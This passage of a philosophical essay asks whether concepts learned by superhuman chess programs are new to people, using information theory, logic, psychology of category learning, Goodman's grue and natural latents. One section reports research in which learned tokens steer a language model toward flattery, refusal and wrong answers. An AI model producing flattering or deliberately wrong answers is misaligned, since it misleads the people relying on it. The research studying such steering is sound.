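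*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) extends the idea by letting one label stand for a block of several features. Naming 40 active features out of 4,000 takes about 319 bits. If the features come in blocks of four, naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. The description must still include the values inside each block. In the paper's experiments on image features, the description was shortest with blocks of two to four features.

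Chess players could do something similar. They could name the set of ten ingredients, which takes 10 bits per use, and state the weights each time, which takes another 80. That makes 90 bits per use instead of 158. If the useful weights vary from one kind of position to another, this is the better choice, and the family of blends is worth naming rather than any precise weighting.

### Definitions that shorten proofs

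The best evidence that names matter comes from logic, where definitions add no theorems about the old terms but can still make an enormous practical difference. A proof often establishes a lemma once and then uses it many times. The rule that permits this is *cut*. The *cut-elimination* theorem for first-order logic shows that any such proof can be rewritten without cuts, but the resulting proof may be unmanageably large.

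*Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) applies automated theorem provers to a problem from the philosopher George Boolos. Some property holds of the number one, and whenever it holds of a number, it holds of the next. Three more axioms describe a function *f* that grows extremely fast. The task is to prove that the property holds of *f*(5, 5). Going up one number at a time would work, but it would take more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Boolos showed that every cut-free first-order proof has a length of about that order, but he also gave a short proof in second-order logic.

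The provers, which work in logics at least as strong as that, could not solve the problem unaided. Benzmüller and colleagues then supplied two shorthand definitions. One calls a property *inductive* if the number one has it and if, whenever a number has it, the next number does too. The other picks out the pairs *x*, *y* for which *f*(*x*, *y*) has every inductive property. With these definitions, several provers found the necessary lemmas by themselves and finished the proof. A single definition, with the other written out inside it, made the search even faster, and one prover needed only a few milliseconds. Both definitions can be eliminated entirely in the provers' own logic.

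Not all of this shortening comes from abbreviation. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) separates the result about proof length from the result about expressive power, since "inductive" generalises over properties, which first-order logic can't do. For the plain logic of "and", "or" and "not", a footnote in *Encoding TLA+ set theory into many-sorted first-order logic* (2015) says that whether definitions can be eliminated efficiently is a major open question, so definitions may or may not shorten proofs much there.

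Computer scientists have automated the search for useful definitions, which they call *library learning*. DreamCoder (2021) and the faster Stitch (2023) search a collection of programs for recurring fragments, and turn a fragment into a named function when this reduces the total length of the library and the programs. Mathematicians have built a much larger library, MathLib, by hand. It contains more than 460,000 definitions and theorems in the proof language Lean. Aksenov and colleagues compared the written length of each entry with its length after replacing every defined term with its definition until only primitives remained.

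One entry of 8 tokens unfolds into about 3.6 × 10³¹ primitives, and the longest unfolded entry has about 10¹⁰⁴. Each added layer of definitions roughly doubles the unfolded length, but the written length hardly changes, with a median of some 50 to 120 tokens from the shallowest entries to those about 300 layers deep. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) points out that even machines a billion times faster than people couldn't handle proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so they would need compressible routes too.

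Weighted combinations gain much less from nesting than mathematical definitions do. If players name a blend, use it in another blend, and continue for 300 layers, the result is still a weighted sum of the original 1,000 concepts. With weights rounded to 8 bits, it takes at most 8,000 bits to write down. The large savings in mathematics come from definitions that generalise, or that build on each other in ways that can't be reduced to a weighted sum, so they are poor evidence that a pure blend is worth naming.

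### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues consider the opposing position, that machine concepts need no new words. People often extend their knowledge without new vocabulary, by combining what they already know into a longer description. On this position, researchers need only a method for translating machine concepts into such descriptions.

The rebuttal is that nobody can work with long descriptions. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". A good word is also neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to so much that the listener learns little from it.

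In principle, one can reuse and combine a long description by putting all of it wherever the word would go, as eliminability guarantees. So the rebuttal is about how much effort a name saves, which researchers can measure.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added one new word to the vocabulary of a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and adjusted only the numbers that represent it. They used 2,100 examples in which a request using the word led to a particular kind of reply, such as a flattering one. They then asked the model twelve questions about what the word meant, had a stronger model condense the answers into one long description, and replaced the word with that description. They also tried replacing it with single synonyms that the model suggested.

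The table shows how far each version moved the model from its usual behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
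| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new word scores higher than the long description on average, but only because of the "like" row. Without that row, the word averages 90% and the description 92%. Ordinary words therefore worked about as well as the new one, which favours the opposing position. But single familiar words did badly, so the new word was replacing a description, not a synonym that people had overlooked.

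This is an easy test for ordinary language, because the researchers had used ordinary language to pick out the behaviours in the first place. The test also measures whether a description works on the model, even if a person may not understand why. One suggested synonym for the one-sentence word was "lack", which an English speaker would not expect to shorten answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the replies of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

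A harder behaviour was giving answers that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. A new word produced such answers in 67% of cases, against 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt. This behaviour may be difficult to describe in existing words, but the researchers compared the new word with examples and not with a long description, so the result doesn't show whether a description would have worked as well.

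Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, ran an independent test on another model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for a plain instruction. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, closing 85.7% compared with 69.2% for the new word. Being able to combine words is supposed to be the great advantage of having them, but when Park and colleagues used both new words at once, the score for suitability to children fell to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues had more success when they trained several words together on examples that included combinations, so new words may need training on combinations to combine well.

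In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), a learned word for answering in French lies closest to the ordinary word "French", while a learned word for combining two instructions lies close to no existing word. The second word isn't necessarily a new concept, since it could still be a blend of several words. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) treats every new word as a weighted combination of old ones. GPT-2 represents each token by 768 numbers, so 768 independent tokens are enough to build any new word, but listing their weights at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. On the second view, whether the word is a new concept depends on whether a much shorter description exists, and closeness to single words doesn't measure that.

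### The objection that a name is only an abbreviation

A defender of the first view can accept that a name is useful in all these ways and still deny that it creates a new concept. "NATO" has replaced "North Atlantic Treaty Organization" in millions of sentences without introducing a new concept.

Boolos's problem shows that an abbreviation can do more than shorten a text. Every use of "inductive" could be replaced by its definition, yet the provers succeeded only when they had the shorthand. The definition changed the search and not the subject matter, as a defender of the first view may reply. But a chess player choosing a move is also searching, and determining what a search can find is much of what people want a concept to do.

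Some evidence suggests that shortening also helps language models. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a new word on eight definitions of *recasting*, in which a language teacher corrects a pupil's sentence by repeating it in the correct form, and compared it with a prompt that contained all eight definitions. The model was supposed to recast faulty sentences, leave correct ones alone and ask a follow-up question. With the definitions in the prompt, it recast 94% of the faulty sentences, compared with 62% with the new word. But it also "corrected" 90% of the correct sentences, compared with 54%, and asked a follow-up question only 63% of the time, compared with 98%. The full definitions seem to have made the model less likely to follow the other instructions.

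But the learned word was not an exact abbreviation, or the two prompts would have had more similar effects. When Sastre and Rosá trained a word on a long article about a fictional tower in Montevideo, the model learned that the tower was a famous landmark there but invented names, dates and heights. Replacing such a word with its definition changes what the model does, so by the first view's criterion the word isn't a mere abbreviation, though it may just be an inexact copy of one.

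"NATO" shows the problem with judging whether a combination is a new concept only by how many words its name saves. People already thought of the alliance as one thing before they shortened its name, so the initials made speech shorter without changing how people thought. A name for a blend of ten chess concepts could do more, if players otherwise had to assemble the blend afresh each time. But then we would need to test what players can do with the name that they couldn't do without it, rather than count the bits in a spoken description.

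## Third view: a concept is new when people cannot do its work with the old ones

On the third view, a concept is new to chess players if it does a job they can't do with the concepts they already have, even if those concepts are enough to define it. How strict this test is depends on what counts as doing the job. A player may be able to *state* a weighted combination of familiar concepts by listing the concepts and their weights. They may be able to *compute* its value in a given position with paper or a machine. Or they may be able, after training, to *apply* it unaided, judging a position correctly on sight without computing the value.

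### Stating, computing and applying

A person can have any one of these abilities without the other two.

| Person | Can state it | Can compute it | Can apply it unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmaster who has just read the recipe for a ten-concept blend | Yes | Yes | No |
| A club player with a program that prints only the blend's total | No | Yes | No |
| A player who has learned the blend from thousands of examples | No | No | Yes |
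| A beginner who has just learned what a forced win is | Yes | No | No |

The last row concerns a different concept, a forced win for White. A beginner can learn in a minute what that means, but no person or machine can work out whether White has one in the starting position.

Doctors often know the words for a symptom and still fail to notice it. The psychologist Lee Brooks describes one such study in a commentary on *The development of features in object concepts* by Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998). Experts and medical students looked at photographs of patients, each showing a clear sign of the patient's disease. When the experimenters described the visible signs in words, both groups' diagnoses became 20% more accurate. When the experimenters suggested the correct diagnosis instead, both groups reported seeing 15% to 30% more of the signs. They said they hadn't noticed signs that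 were obvious once someone pointed them out.

Brooks also describes the "butterfly rash" of lupus, which spreads across the nose and both cheeks. The rash varies a lot from patient to patient, so students who know the definition still have to learn which variations count, even though the name seems to combine two ideas they already have.

The third view has a test of its own only if a combination of familiar concepts counts as old only when people can apply it unaided. If it counted as old whenever people could state it, the third view would be the first view with a limit on the statement's length. If it counted as old whenever people could compute it by any means, nothing that a program does could be new to people, because anyone can run the program.

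A defender of the better-use account will answer that applying a blend unaided is a skill. Chess players who practise weighing space against material get quicker and more accurate, and we don't credit them with a new concept each time they improve. So the third view needs a way to distinguish a better weighting of old features from a new feature.

### Weighting old features or creating new ones

Schyns and colleagues use "feature" for any property that the mind processes as a single element, whether or not the person is aware of it. They distinguish *feature weighting*, in which people learning to sort objects pay more attention to features they already register, from *feature creation*, in which people begin to register new ones. At the symposium *Learning New Features of Representation* (1994), Schyns had suggested that people add a fragment of an object to their features when it separates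 members of a category from non-members. He thought this probably happens when people learn to interpret X-rays or to tell the sex of chickens.

Schyns and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone has created a feature or reweighted an existing one, because a feature with zero weight has the same effect as no feature. They therefore infer creation when an explanation by weighting would require an implausibly large number of ready-made features. Their example is a flat shape with 20 bumps around its edge. A part could start at any bump and include 1 to 19 bumps, which makes 380 possible parts. If learning only changes weights, a learner who comes to rely on one of these parts must already have had a feature for it, and presumably for the other 379 as well.

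Schyns and Murphy ran experiments with smooth, lumpy, three-dimensional shapes that looked like rocks. Untrained people disagreed about where one part of a rock ended and the next began. All the rocks in a category shared a small group of adjoining lumps, and the rest of each rock was random. People first learned to name the categories. They then outlined the parts of each rock with a pen or a computer mouse, so they could mark any fragment, including one that has no name. They tended to outline the lumps that identified the category, and they divided the rocks differently than they had before training.

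An outline is a deliberate report, though, so people may have marked what they knew to be useful. Singh and Landau, in another commentary, point out that the outlines still followed the inward bends of the surface, where human vision tends to divide shapes. People differed only in whether they treated certain neighbouring lumps as one part or two. This weakens the argument from implausible numbers, since the learners were not choosing freely among hundreds of parts. But treating two things as one is the change that matters for a blend.

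Schyns and Rodet tested for that change with drawings of "Martian cells". Cells of type X contained a blob *x*, cells of type Y contained a blob *y*, and cells of type XY contained both blobs side by side. One group learned X, then Y, then XY, and the other group learned XY first. Both groups learned to sort all three types reliably, and then saw cells in which the two blobs were separated. The group that had started with X and Y called these cells XY, while the group that had started with XY called them X or Y. The first group seems to have understood XY as "*x* and *y*", and the second as one particular shape.

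This is good evidence that the order of learning affects what people treat as one thing. It is weaker evidence about pure blends such as poise, which have no Padoa pair. The single shape has one because its two blobs must be next to each other. A cell with the blobs together and a cell with the blobs apart agree on *x* and *y*, but only the first contains the shape, so the shape counts as new relative to those two features even on the first view.

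### Are the new features only combinations?

Several commentators argued that the supposedly new features were combinations of old ones. Tijsseling holds that everything people see is built from a fixed set of primitives supplied by evolution, such as lines, angles and colours. The letter A may at first look like a scribble of three lines. After many repetitions it becomes a feature in its own right, which the person can spot much faster on a page full of scribbles. But the new feature represents nothing that the three lines couldn't. Braisby and Franks explain the Martian cells by whether the order of lessons gives the learner a reason to reuse X and Y. Someone who already knows X and Y when XY comes along has a reason to reuse them, while someone who starts with XY doesn't.

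Latimer thinks we can't say whether a feature is new until we have specified the starting features and how objects break down into them. For example, we can't tell from a list of a letter's strokes whether the letter is symmetrical, but we can if the list also gives each stroke's position. He suspects that whenever one way of dividing up an object fails to yield a property, some other way will yield it.

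Palmeri objects to the argument from implausible numbers. Psychologists once thought it implausible that people classify things by comparing them with a huge store of remembered examples, because they assumed memory was too small. By 1998, such theories were among the most successful in the field. Palmeri can easily imagine a simple mechanism that shifts attention among a great many features. He finds it harder to accept an unexplained mechanism that creates just the right features.

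In their reply, *Ways of featuring in object categorization* (1998), Schyns and colleagues describe two ways a feature can be new. They illustrate one with a Martian whose vision works like dough. If a teddy bear leaves its imprint in the dough, the Martian can cut around the outline and keep the whole bear as one feature, without having any features for ears or paws. They argue that human vision can similarly take a shape directly from the pattern of light on the retina, which they regard as raw material rather than a set of features. The other way is *chunking*, in which people first see separate parts and later fuse them. A chunk comes from older features, but a person can perceive it without perceiving its parts, and responds to it faster than their responses to the parts would predict.

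The dough argument doesn't apply to a weighted combination of familiar chess concepts, because players already recognise its ingredients. The chunking argument might. Tijsseling grants that having a feature for the letter A makes people faster, and denies only that it lets them represent anything more. A defender of the first view will say that no new concept has appeared, but a defender of the third can say that one has if the gain in speed is large enough to let people do something they couldn't do before.

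French and Weaver accept that people create features, but they think adults seldom need to do so for everyday objects because they acquired the necessary features long ago. They expect people to create features much more often in abstract fields, and they list chess first.

### When several parts become one unit

If chunking is real, it should affect response times. Suppose someone has an 80% chance of detecting any one part of an object within half a second. If they detect five parts independently and at the same time, their chance of detecting all five within half a second is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If they manage it 60% of the time after practice, either practice has raised their chance for each part to about 90%, or they no longer detect the five parts independently. A researcher can rule out the first explanation by measuring how fast people detect single parts after similar practice.

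Goldstone (2000), in *Unitization during Category Learning*, ran five experiments on this question. Some people could sort the objects by attending to a single part, while others had to attend to five parts together. In the first four experiments, the five-part task became much easier with practice, but the one-part task did not, and neither did tasks with several parts that couldn't form a unit. In the fifth experiment, after prolonged practice, people responded faster than would be expected if they perceived each part independently and then combined the evidence. Response times also include steps such as pressing a key, which happen only once however many parts there are, so Goldstone used a mathematical technique called a Fourier transform to separate the timing of those steps from the rest.

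People perceive some combinations of properties as a unit without any training. Most adults can attend to an object's size and ignore its brightness, but they find it hard to attend to a colour's brightness and ignore its saturation (how vivid it is). Little, Nosofsky and colleagues (2013) studied how quickly people classify objects whose properties are hard to separate. The response times best fitted a model in which information about both properties is combined in a single channel before the person decides, which is close to what a weighted sum does. Adults can learn to tell brightness and saturation apart with training, so in this case they perceive the combination before they learn to separate its components.

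A unit can also make some tasks harder. Williams, Gauthier and Tarr trained people for ten hours to recognise "Greebles", invented creatures that all have the same arrangement of parts. After training, people became worse at recognising one part of a Greeble when the experimenters rotated the other parts by 15 degrees, but the rotation made no significant difference to beginners. If training had only improved the weights people gave to each part, rotating some parts should not have made another harder to recognise.

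These results suggest a way to test whether chess players have learned poise as a single unit. If they have, they should judge it faster than they could judge material, space and king exposure independently, and they might become slower at judging space alone. But Goldstone found that the effect of practice depended on whether the parts touched and how close together they were. Material and space are spread across the whole board and have no fixed shape, so the results from line drawings are weak evidence that they would fuse.

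The corresponding question is harder to pose for a neural network. At the 1994 symposium, Mike Mozer considered a network with one stage that extracts features and another that uses them to classify things. If both stages are ordinary multilayer networks, they do not differ in kind, so Mozer called the boundary between them "ill-defined". He proposed limiting the second stage to simple rules or comparisons with examples, so that whatever the first stage supplies counts as a feature. AlphaZero has no such restriction. Whether it "uses" a blend as a unit or computes it from the concepts in it may therefore depend on the layer at which a researcher decides feature extraction ends.

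### Weighted sums that people learn but cannot put into words

Psychologists have also studied categories that depend on a weighted sum. In an invented example, the objects are lines up to 10 cm long, tilted by up to 90 degrees. A line belongs to category A if its length, as a fraction of 10 cm, and its tilt, as a fraction of 90 degrees, add up to more than 1. Otherwise it belongs to B. A 6 cm line tilted at 45 degrees scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and is an A, while a 6 cm line tilted at 27 degrees scores 0.9 and is a B. Learners see one line at a time, guess its category and find out whether they were right.

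These are called *information-integration* categories. People can learn to sort items into them but find it hard to say how, because centimetres and degrees have no common unit. In *rule-based* categories, a learner can work out and state the rule, such as "longer than 5 cm". Roeder and Ashby (2016), in *What is Automatized during Perceptual Categorization?*, gave 27 people 12,300 trials each on one kind of category or the other. They hold that information-integration categories require *procedural learning*, the gradual learning that also underlies physical skills. The chapter *Multiple Systems of Perceptual Category Learning* presents the COVIS theory, in which separate brain systems learn the two kinds of category.

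Newell, Dunn and Kalish (2011), in *Systems of category learning*, criticise what researchers often present as the best evidence for separate systems, and ask whether only theories with several systems can explain it. The third view could still be right if they are, because a single system could also learn things that people can't put into words. Supporting the third view requires evidence that people's judgements go beyond anything they can say, and accuracy alone doesn't establish that.

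In the invented example, if the lines are spread evenly over all lengths and tilts, the rule "longer than 5 cm" sorts 75% of them correctly. Under a slightly longer rule, a short line is an A if it is tilted by more than 67.5 degrees, and a long line is an A if it is tilted by more than 22.5 degrees. This rule sorts 87.5% correctly, and anyone could state it as "short ones must be steep, long ones need only a slight tilt". A rule with four such steps reaches about 94%. So someone who scores 85% may not be using the weighted sum.

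Better evidence comes from cases where the sum and the stated rule disagree. A 4.5 cm line tilted at 63 degrees scores 1.15, so it is an A by the sum but a B by the two-step rule. If people claim to follow the two-step rule but reliably call such lines A, they know something they haven't managed to put into words.

Even then, they may not have a concept. Roeder and Ashby distinguish two things that practice could make automatic: an abstract rule, and associations between particular stimuli and responses. Someone who has only learned which keys to press for certain lines should do badly with unfamiliar lines or a different way of answering. The third view should count the weighted sum as a new concept only if the learner can use it in such cases.

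Learners may also not perceive the dimensions that the experimenter combined. Roark, Plaut and Holt, who used a neural network to model how earlier experience affects category learning, point out that researchers usually assume a direct, linear relationship between the physical dimensions they manipulate and the ones people perceive. For example, an experimenter might define a category of rectangles by adding height to width, but participants might just see big rectangles.

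### Why a blend is hard to use at the board

People can keep only about four items in mind at once, and only for a matter of seconds. One might expect this to put a ten-concept blend out of reach, but a weighted sum makes modest demands on memory because a player can add it up in stages. At any moment they need only the running total, the next concept score and its weight, however many concepts the blend contains. (They could read the weights off a card.)

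Following the recipe takes a long time. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, scores each on ten concepts, and takes five seconds to judge each score and multiply it by its weight. Looking just one move ahead would take 300 such steps, or 25 minutes, and a game of 40 moves would take almost 17 hours. A player who could see the total at a glance could use it in a tournament, which the recipe doesn't let anyone do.

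Combinations that aren't additive strain memory much sooner. Suppose the danger from an exposed king depends on how cramped its side is, and that how much this matters depends on whether the queens are still on the board and whether the centre is open. A player can't judge these four things one at a time and add up the results, because the effect of each depends on the others. Holding all four in mind already fills the available space, and ten concepts can form 210 different sets of four. If a player learns to see "exposed and cramped" as one thing, it takes up one place instead of two, much as naming groups of symbols helps the limited mind that Rule and Piantadosi imagine. So a unit saves time when the combination is a sum, but it can make some judgements possible when the ingredients interact.

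### A test that depends on who takes it

On the third view, whether a blend is new depends on the person, their training and their tools. It may be new to an amateur but not to a professional, and it may stop being new to a player after months of training. A player may be unable to work it out at the board but do so easily at home with a computer. One could object that this view doesn't address whether AlphaZero itself has a new concept, since nothing inside AlphaZero changes when a player gains access to a computer.

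The dispute was about human understanding from the start. On the new-concepts account, people lack something the program has, and whether they lack it depends on facts about people. CheckRaiseMate, too, wanted an idea that would make sense to players once they saw it. Whether a concept is new can still be a matter of fact, as long as one says which people are meant and under what conditions. For superhuman chess, a reasonable choice would be strong players with normal thinking time and no outside help, who have had every chance to practise with the old concepts.

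That last condition matters because of the zero-weight problem. Players who fail to use a blend may lack a concept, or they may never have tried the right weights. An experiment could give one group the recipe and let them practise with it. A second group would practise for the same number of hours on positions marked with the blend's total, without seeing the recipe. Both groups would then judge new positions quickly. If the second group did clearly better, learning the blend as a whole would have given them an ability that the first group did not get from the old concepts and the right weights. If both did equally well, the better-use account would look stronger, unless response times showed that the first group had also fused the ingredients into a unit.

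The third view has a harder problem with combinations that nobody can learn to apply, even after years of training. If a concept is new whenever people can't do its work with their old ones, such a combination would count as new, but so would a sum of 16,384 arbitrary pairs of piece placements, simply because it is too much arithmetic for anyone. It is more plausible to add that people must be able to do the work after training, which Schut and colleagues in effect required when they tried to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. With this condition, however, the third view would not count a combination that no human can learn as a new concept for people, even if a program could beat everyone by using it.

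## Fourth view: the line depends on the vocabulary one starts from

Under each of the first three views, one starts with a list of familiar concepts and asks what a candidate adds to it. Sceptics who hold the fourth view object that the choice of list determines the answer. Whether AlphaZero's concept is "kind of a mixture" of easier ones, as jk_182 called it on Lichess, depends on which concepts one treats as basic.

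In the invented rule, a basic concept and the weighted mixture can easily swap roles. Poise is 1.0 × material + 0.3 × space − 0.5 × king exposure. Suppose a program has poise, space and king exposure as its basic concepts, but not material. It can define material as poise − 0.3 × space + 0.5 × king exposure. For the move that wins a pawn in the earlier table, this gives 0 − 0 + 1.0 = 1, which is correct. Someone who had learned this vocabulary first would regard material as the finely weighted mixture, and might well ask whether it had any unity.

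### Grue and bleen

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the classic version of this argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using colours. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before some future date, say the start of 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. *Bleen* is the same with the colours swapped. A person who grew up with grue and bleen could define green and blue in the same way, even though most people feel that green is simple and grue is a contrived compound.

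| Term | Among things examined before 2050 | Among all other things |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | The green ones | The blue ones |
| Bleen | The blue ones | The green ones |
| Green | The grue ones | The bleen ones |
| Blue | The bleen ones | The grue ones |

If mentioning a date makes a term compound, then grue is compound for us and green is compound for them.

Goodman was interested in prediction. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after 2050. Goodman's solution was that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in far more predictions. That makes the difference between the two terms a matter of linguistic history, as a sceptic about new concepts would expect.

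Both speakers in this example also need a third idea, that of being examined before 2050. Rectangles are a cleaner case because each vocabulary has only two quantities.

### Two ways to describe a rectangle

A rectangle's area is its height times its width, and its aspect ratio is its height divided by its width. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition and division into subtraction, so

log area = log height + log width

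log aspect ratio = log height − log width

Area and aspect ratio are therefore weighted combinations of height and width on a logarithmic scale. But the reverse also holds:

log height = ½ × log area + ½ × log aspect ratio

log width = ½ × log area − ½ × log aspect ratio

If a rectangle is 8 cm high and 2 cm wide, the base-2 logarithms of its height and width are 3 and 1. Its area is 16 cm² and its aspect ratio is 4, with logarithms 4 and 2. Half the sum of 4 and 2 is 3, the log height, and half their difference is 1, the log width. The halves depend only on the choice of units, so they don't make height and width any less basic. If we divide log area and log aspect ratio by √2, the same formulas convert between the pairs in both directions. Geometrically, the two pairs are sets of axes in the same plane, at 45 degrees to each other.

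People might still use one pair and not the other. Psychologists have tried to find out by asking people how different various rectangles look, but the answers can only show which pair people use if people combine differences in a certain way. Suppose they add up the differences along each dimension. For someone who uses height and width, doubling a rectangle's height changes the total by 1, and doubling both height and width changes it by 2. For someone who uses area and aspect ratio, both changes come to 2. So the first person should find the second change twice as large, and the second person should find the changes equal. But if people judge by straight-line distance on the sheet, both pairs predict the same judgements, because turning the axes doesn't change those distances.

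Krantz and Tversky (1975), in *Similarity of rectangles*, treated area and shape as the dimensions that people find compelling. They concluded that the two interact, so that the effect of a difference in one depends on the other, and no simple distance model fits. Other psychologists later reanalysed such data and found that the interaction disappears when rectangles are described by height and width on suitably stretched scales. They then ran an experiment in which 42 people judged every pair in a set of 16 rectangles twice. Height and width fitted the judgements of all but two people well, with each extra centimetre counting for less on larger rectangles. This was true even of the group whose rectangles formed a grid of areas and shapes. There were some signs of a more complicated rule, so it is not fully settled which dimensions people use.

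Aspect ratio does seem to be a dimension people can perceive. In *Subjectively interpreted shape dimensions as privileged and orthogonal axes*, participants analysed shapes by aspect ratio and by the curvature of the shape's central axis. The two did not correlate in judgements of overall similarity, and a speeded sorting task also suggested that people can separate them. But this experiment compared aspect ratio with curvature, not with height and width.

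A sceptic can accept any of these findings. They are about human perception, and a creature with different eyes might prefer the other pair.

### Lewis on natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis thought that some vocabularies are objectively better than others. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that a small number of properties are perfectly *natural*. Things that share one of them really resemble each other, and the basic laws of nature are about them. Mass and electric charge are plausible examples. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how simply they can be defined, step by step, from the perfectly natural ones. Green would need a long definition in terms of physics, but grue would need that definition, another one for blue, and a date. So green is more natural than grue, even though each can be used to define the other.

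The length of a definition depends on the language it is written in. Lewis measures from the perfectly natural properties, but a speaker who measured from grue and bleen would get the opposite ranking. The invariance theorem allows both rankings because it fixes lengths only up to a constant. Lewis could reply that he takes the natural properties as given, rather than inferring them from short definitions, because he thinks we also need them to explain laws, resemblance and meaning. That is a serious argument, but it only helps people who already accept that one starting vocabulary is privileged.

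Physics is little help in choosing a base vocabulary for chess. The closest thing to a natural one is the rules, which are stated in terms of pieces, squares and moves. But a concept's closeness to the rules is a poor guide to its familiarity. King exposure can be defined using only squares and attacks, while defining material requires a list of piece values that the rules don't contain. Yet beginners learn to count material long before they can judge an exposed king.

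### Density and the laws it appears in

Density is mass divided by volume, so the logarithm of density is the logarithm of mass minus the logarithm of volume, a weighted combination with weights of 1 and −1. On the first view, anyone who has the concepts of mass and volume already has everything in the concept of density.

Children seem to be a counterexample. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985) argued in *On differentiation* that young children can tell size from weight but have a single concept for weight and density, which covers both "heavy" and "heavy for its size". A child with this concept might call a small piece of steel heavier than a large piece of aluminium that weighs more.

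A child can judge how big things are and how heavy they feel without having the concept of density. But if Smith, Carey and Wiser are right, the child doesn't get density by dividing adult weight by size, because the child doesn't have the adult concept of weight yet. The adult concepts of weight and density both develop from the earlier, blurred concept. A researcher who listed "weight" and "size" as the child's old vocabulary would be describing what the child ended up with. This supports the sceptics' warning about starting lists, though it also shows that density is more than an arbitrary pairing of two old terms.

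The best reason to treat density as its own concept is that it appears in laws that neither mass nor volume can support alone. The figures for the four solid blocks below are invented.

| Block | Mass | Volume | Density | In water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 g | 100 cm³ | 0.5 g/cm³ | Floats |
| B | 50 g | 25 cm³ | 2 g/cm³ | Sinks |
| C | 200 g | 400 cm³ | 0.5 g/cm³ | Floats |
| D | 200 g | 100 cm³ | 2 g/cm³ | Sinks |

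A has the same mass as B and the same volume as D, but B and D sink and A does not. Density alone always predicts the result, because a solid block sinks in water when its density is above 1 g/cm³.

Mass and volume together also give the right answer, since under the law a block sinks when its mass in grams exceeds its volume in cubic centimetres. Density therefore adds no new distinction, but it gives a single number that stays the same when someone cuts up the block. A person who has seen one solid piece of a metal sink can then predict that every other solid piece of that metal will sink.

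A sceptic can turn this around as well, because mass is density times volume. Laws don't make density more basic for every purpose, either: mass tells us how hard a block is to lift, and volume tells us whether it will fit in a box. But for a given prediction, some quantities work on their own and others don't, and renaming them won't change which. (Goodman would add that a version of density that switches to something else in 2050 fits the same four blocks. The observations rule out mass alone, but not every rival of that kind.)

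Poise would have a similar claim if White won about equally often from all positions with the same poise, whatever combination of factors produced it, and if no simpler quantity predicted White's results as well. The name would then support a generalisation about chess.

### Quantities that two different models must share

John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to work out which quantities can be translated between minds with different concepts, without first choosing a privileged vocabulary. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study *latents*, the quantities that a model uses to explain observations but doesn't observe directly. They take two observable parts of the world and set two conditions:

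- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough by itself to work out the latent.

A latent that satisfies both is a *natural latent*. Their examples include the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature from a small chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one chunk gives us almost no further information about a distant one.

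Density fits the definition too. Take two samples of the same unknown metal, each cut to a random size. We can work out the density from the mass and volume of either sample, so it is redundant. Once we know the density, the first sample's measurements don't help us predict the second's, so it also mediates. The first sample's mass is not a natural latent, because we can't work it out from the second sample. The weights matter too, because if we subtracted 0.9 times log volume from log mass, instead of log volume itself, large and small samples of the same metal would give different totals. So in this case the two conditions determine the blend and its weights, without anyone deciding whether mass or density is basic.

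The main theorem concerns two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the two parts but may explain them with different latents, both of which must satisfy mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that, whatever latent Bob uses, hers will be a function of it, meaning that its value always fixes the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can have this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

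In the proof, any information the two parts share must pass through Bob's latent because it mediates. If Alice's latent is redundant, both parts contain its value, so Bob's latent must contain it too. In the other direction, Bob could use either the whole first part or the whole second part as his latent, since both satisfy mediation. Alice's guarantee covers both possibilities only if each part alone determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

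The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a single fair flip. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

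These results are useful, but their assumptions limit how far they apply to superhuman programs. Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions, and a superhuman chess program is interesting where its predictions differ from a grandmaster's. They need to agree only about the two parts in question, so the theorem could still apply where the program and the grandmaster make the same predictions. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same two parts, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts become independent once we know some quantity that either part alone would reveal.

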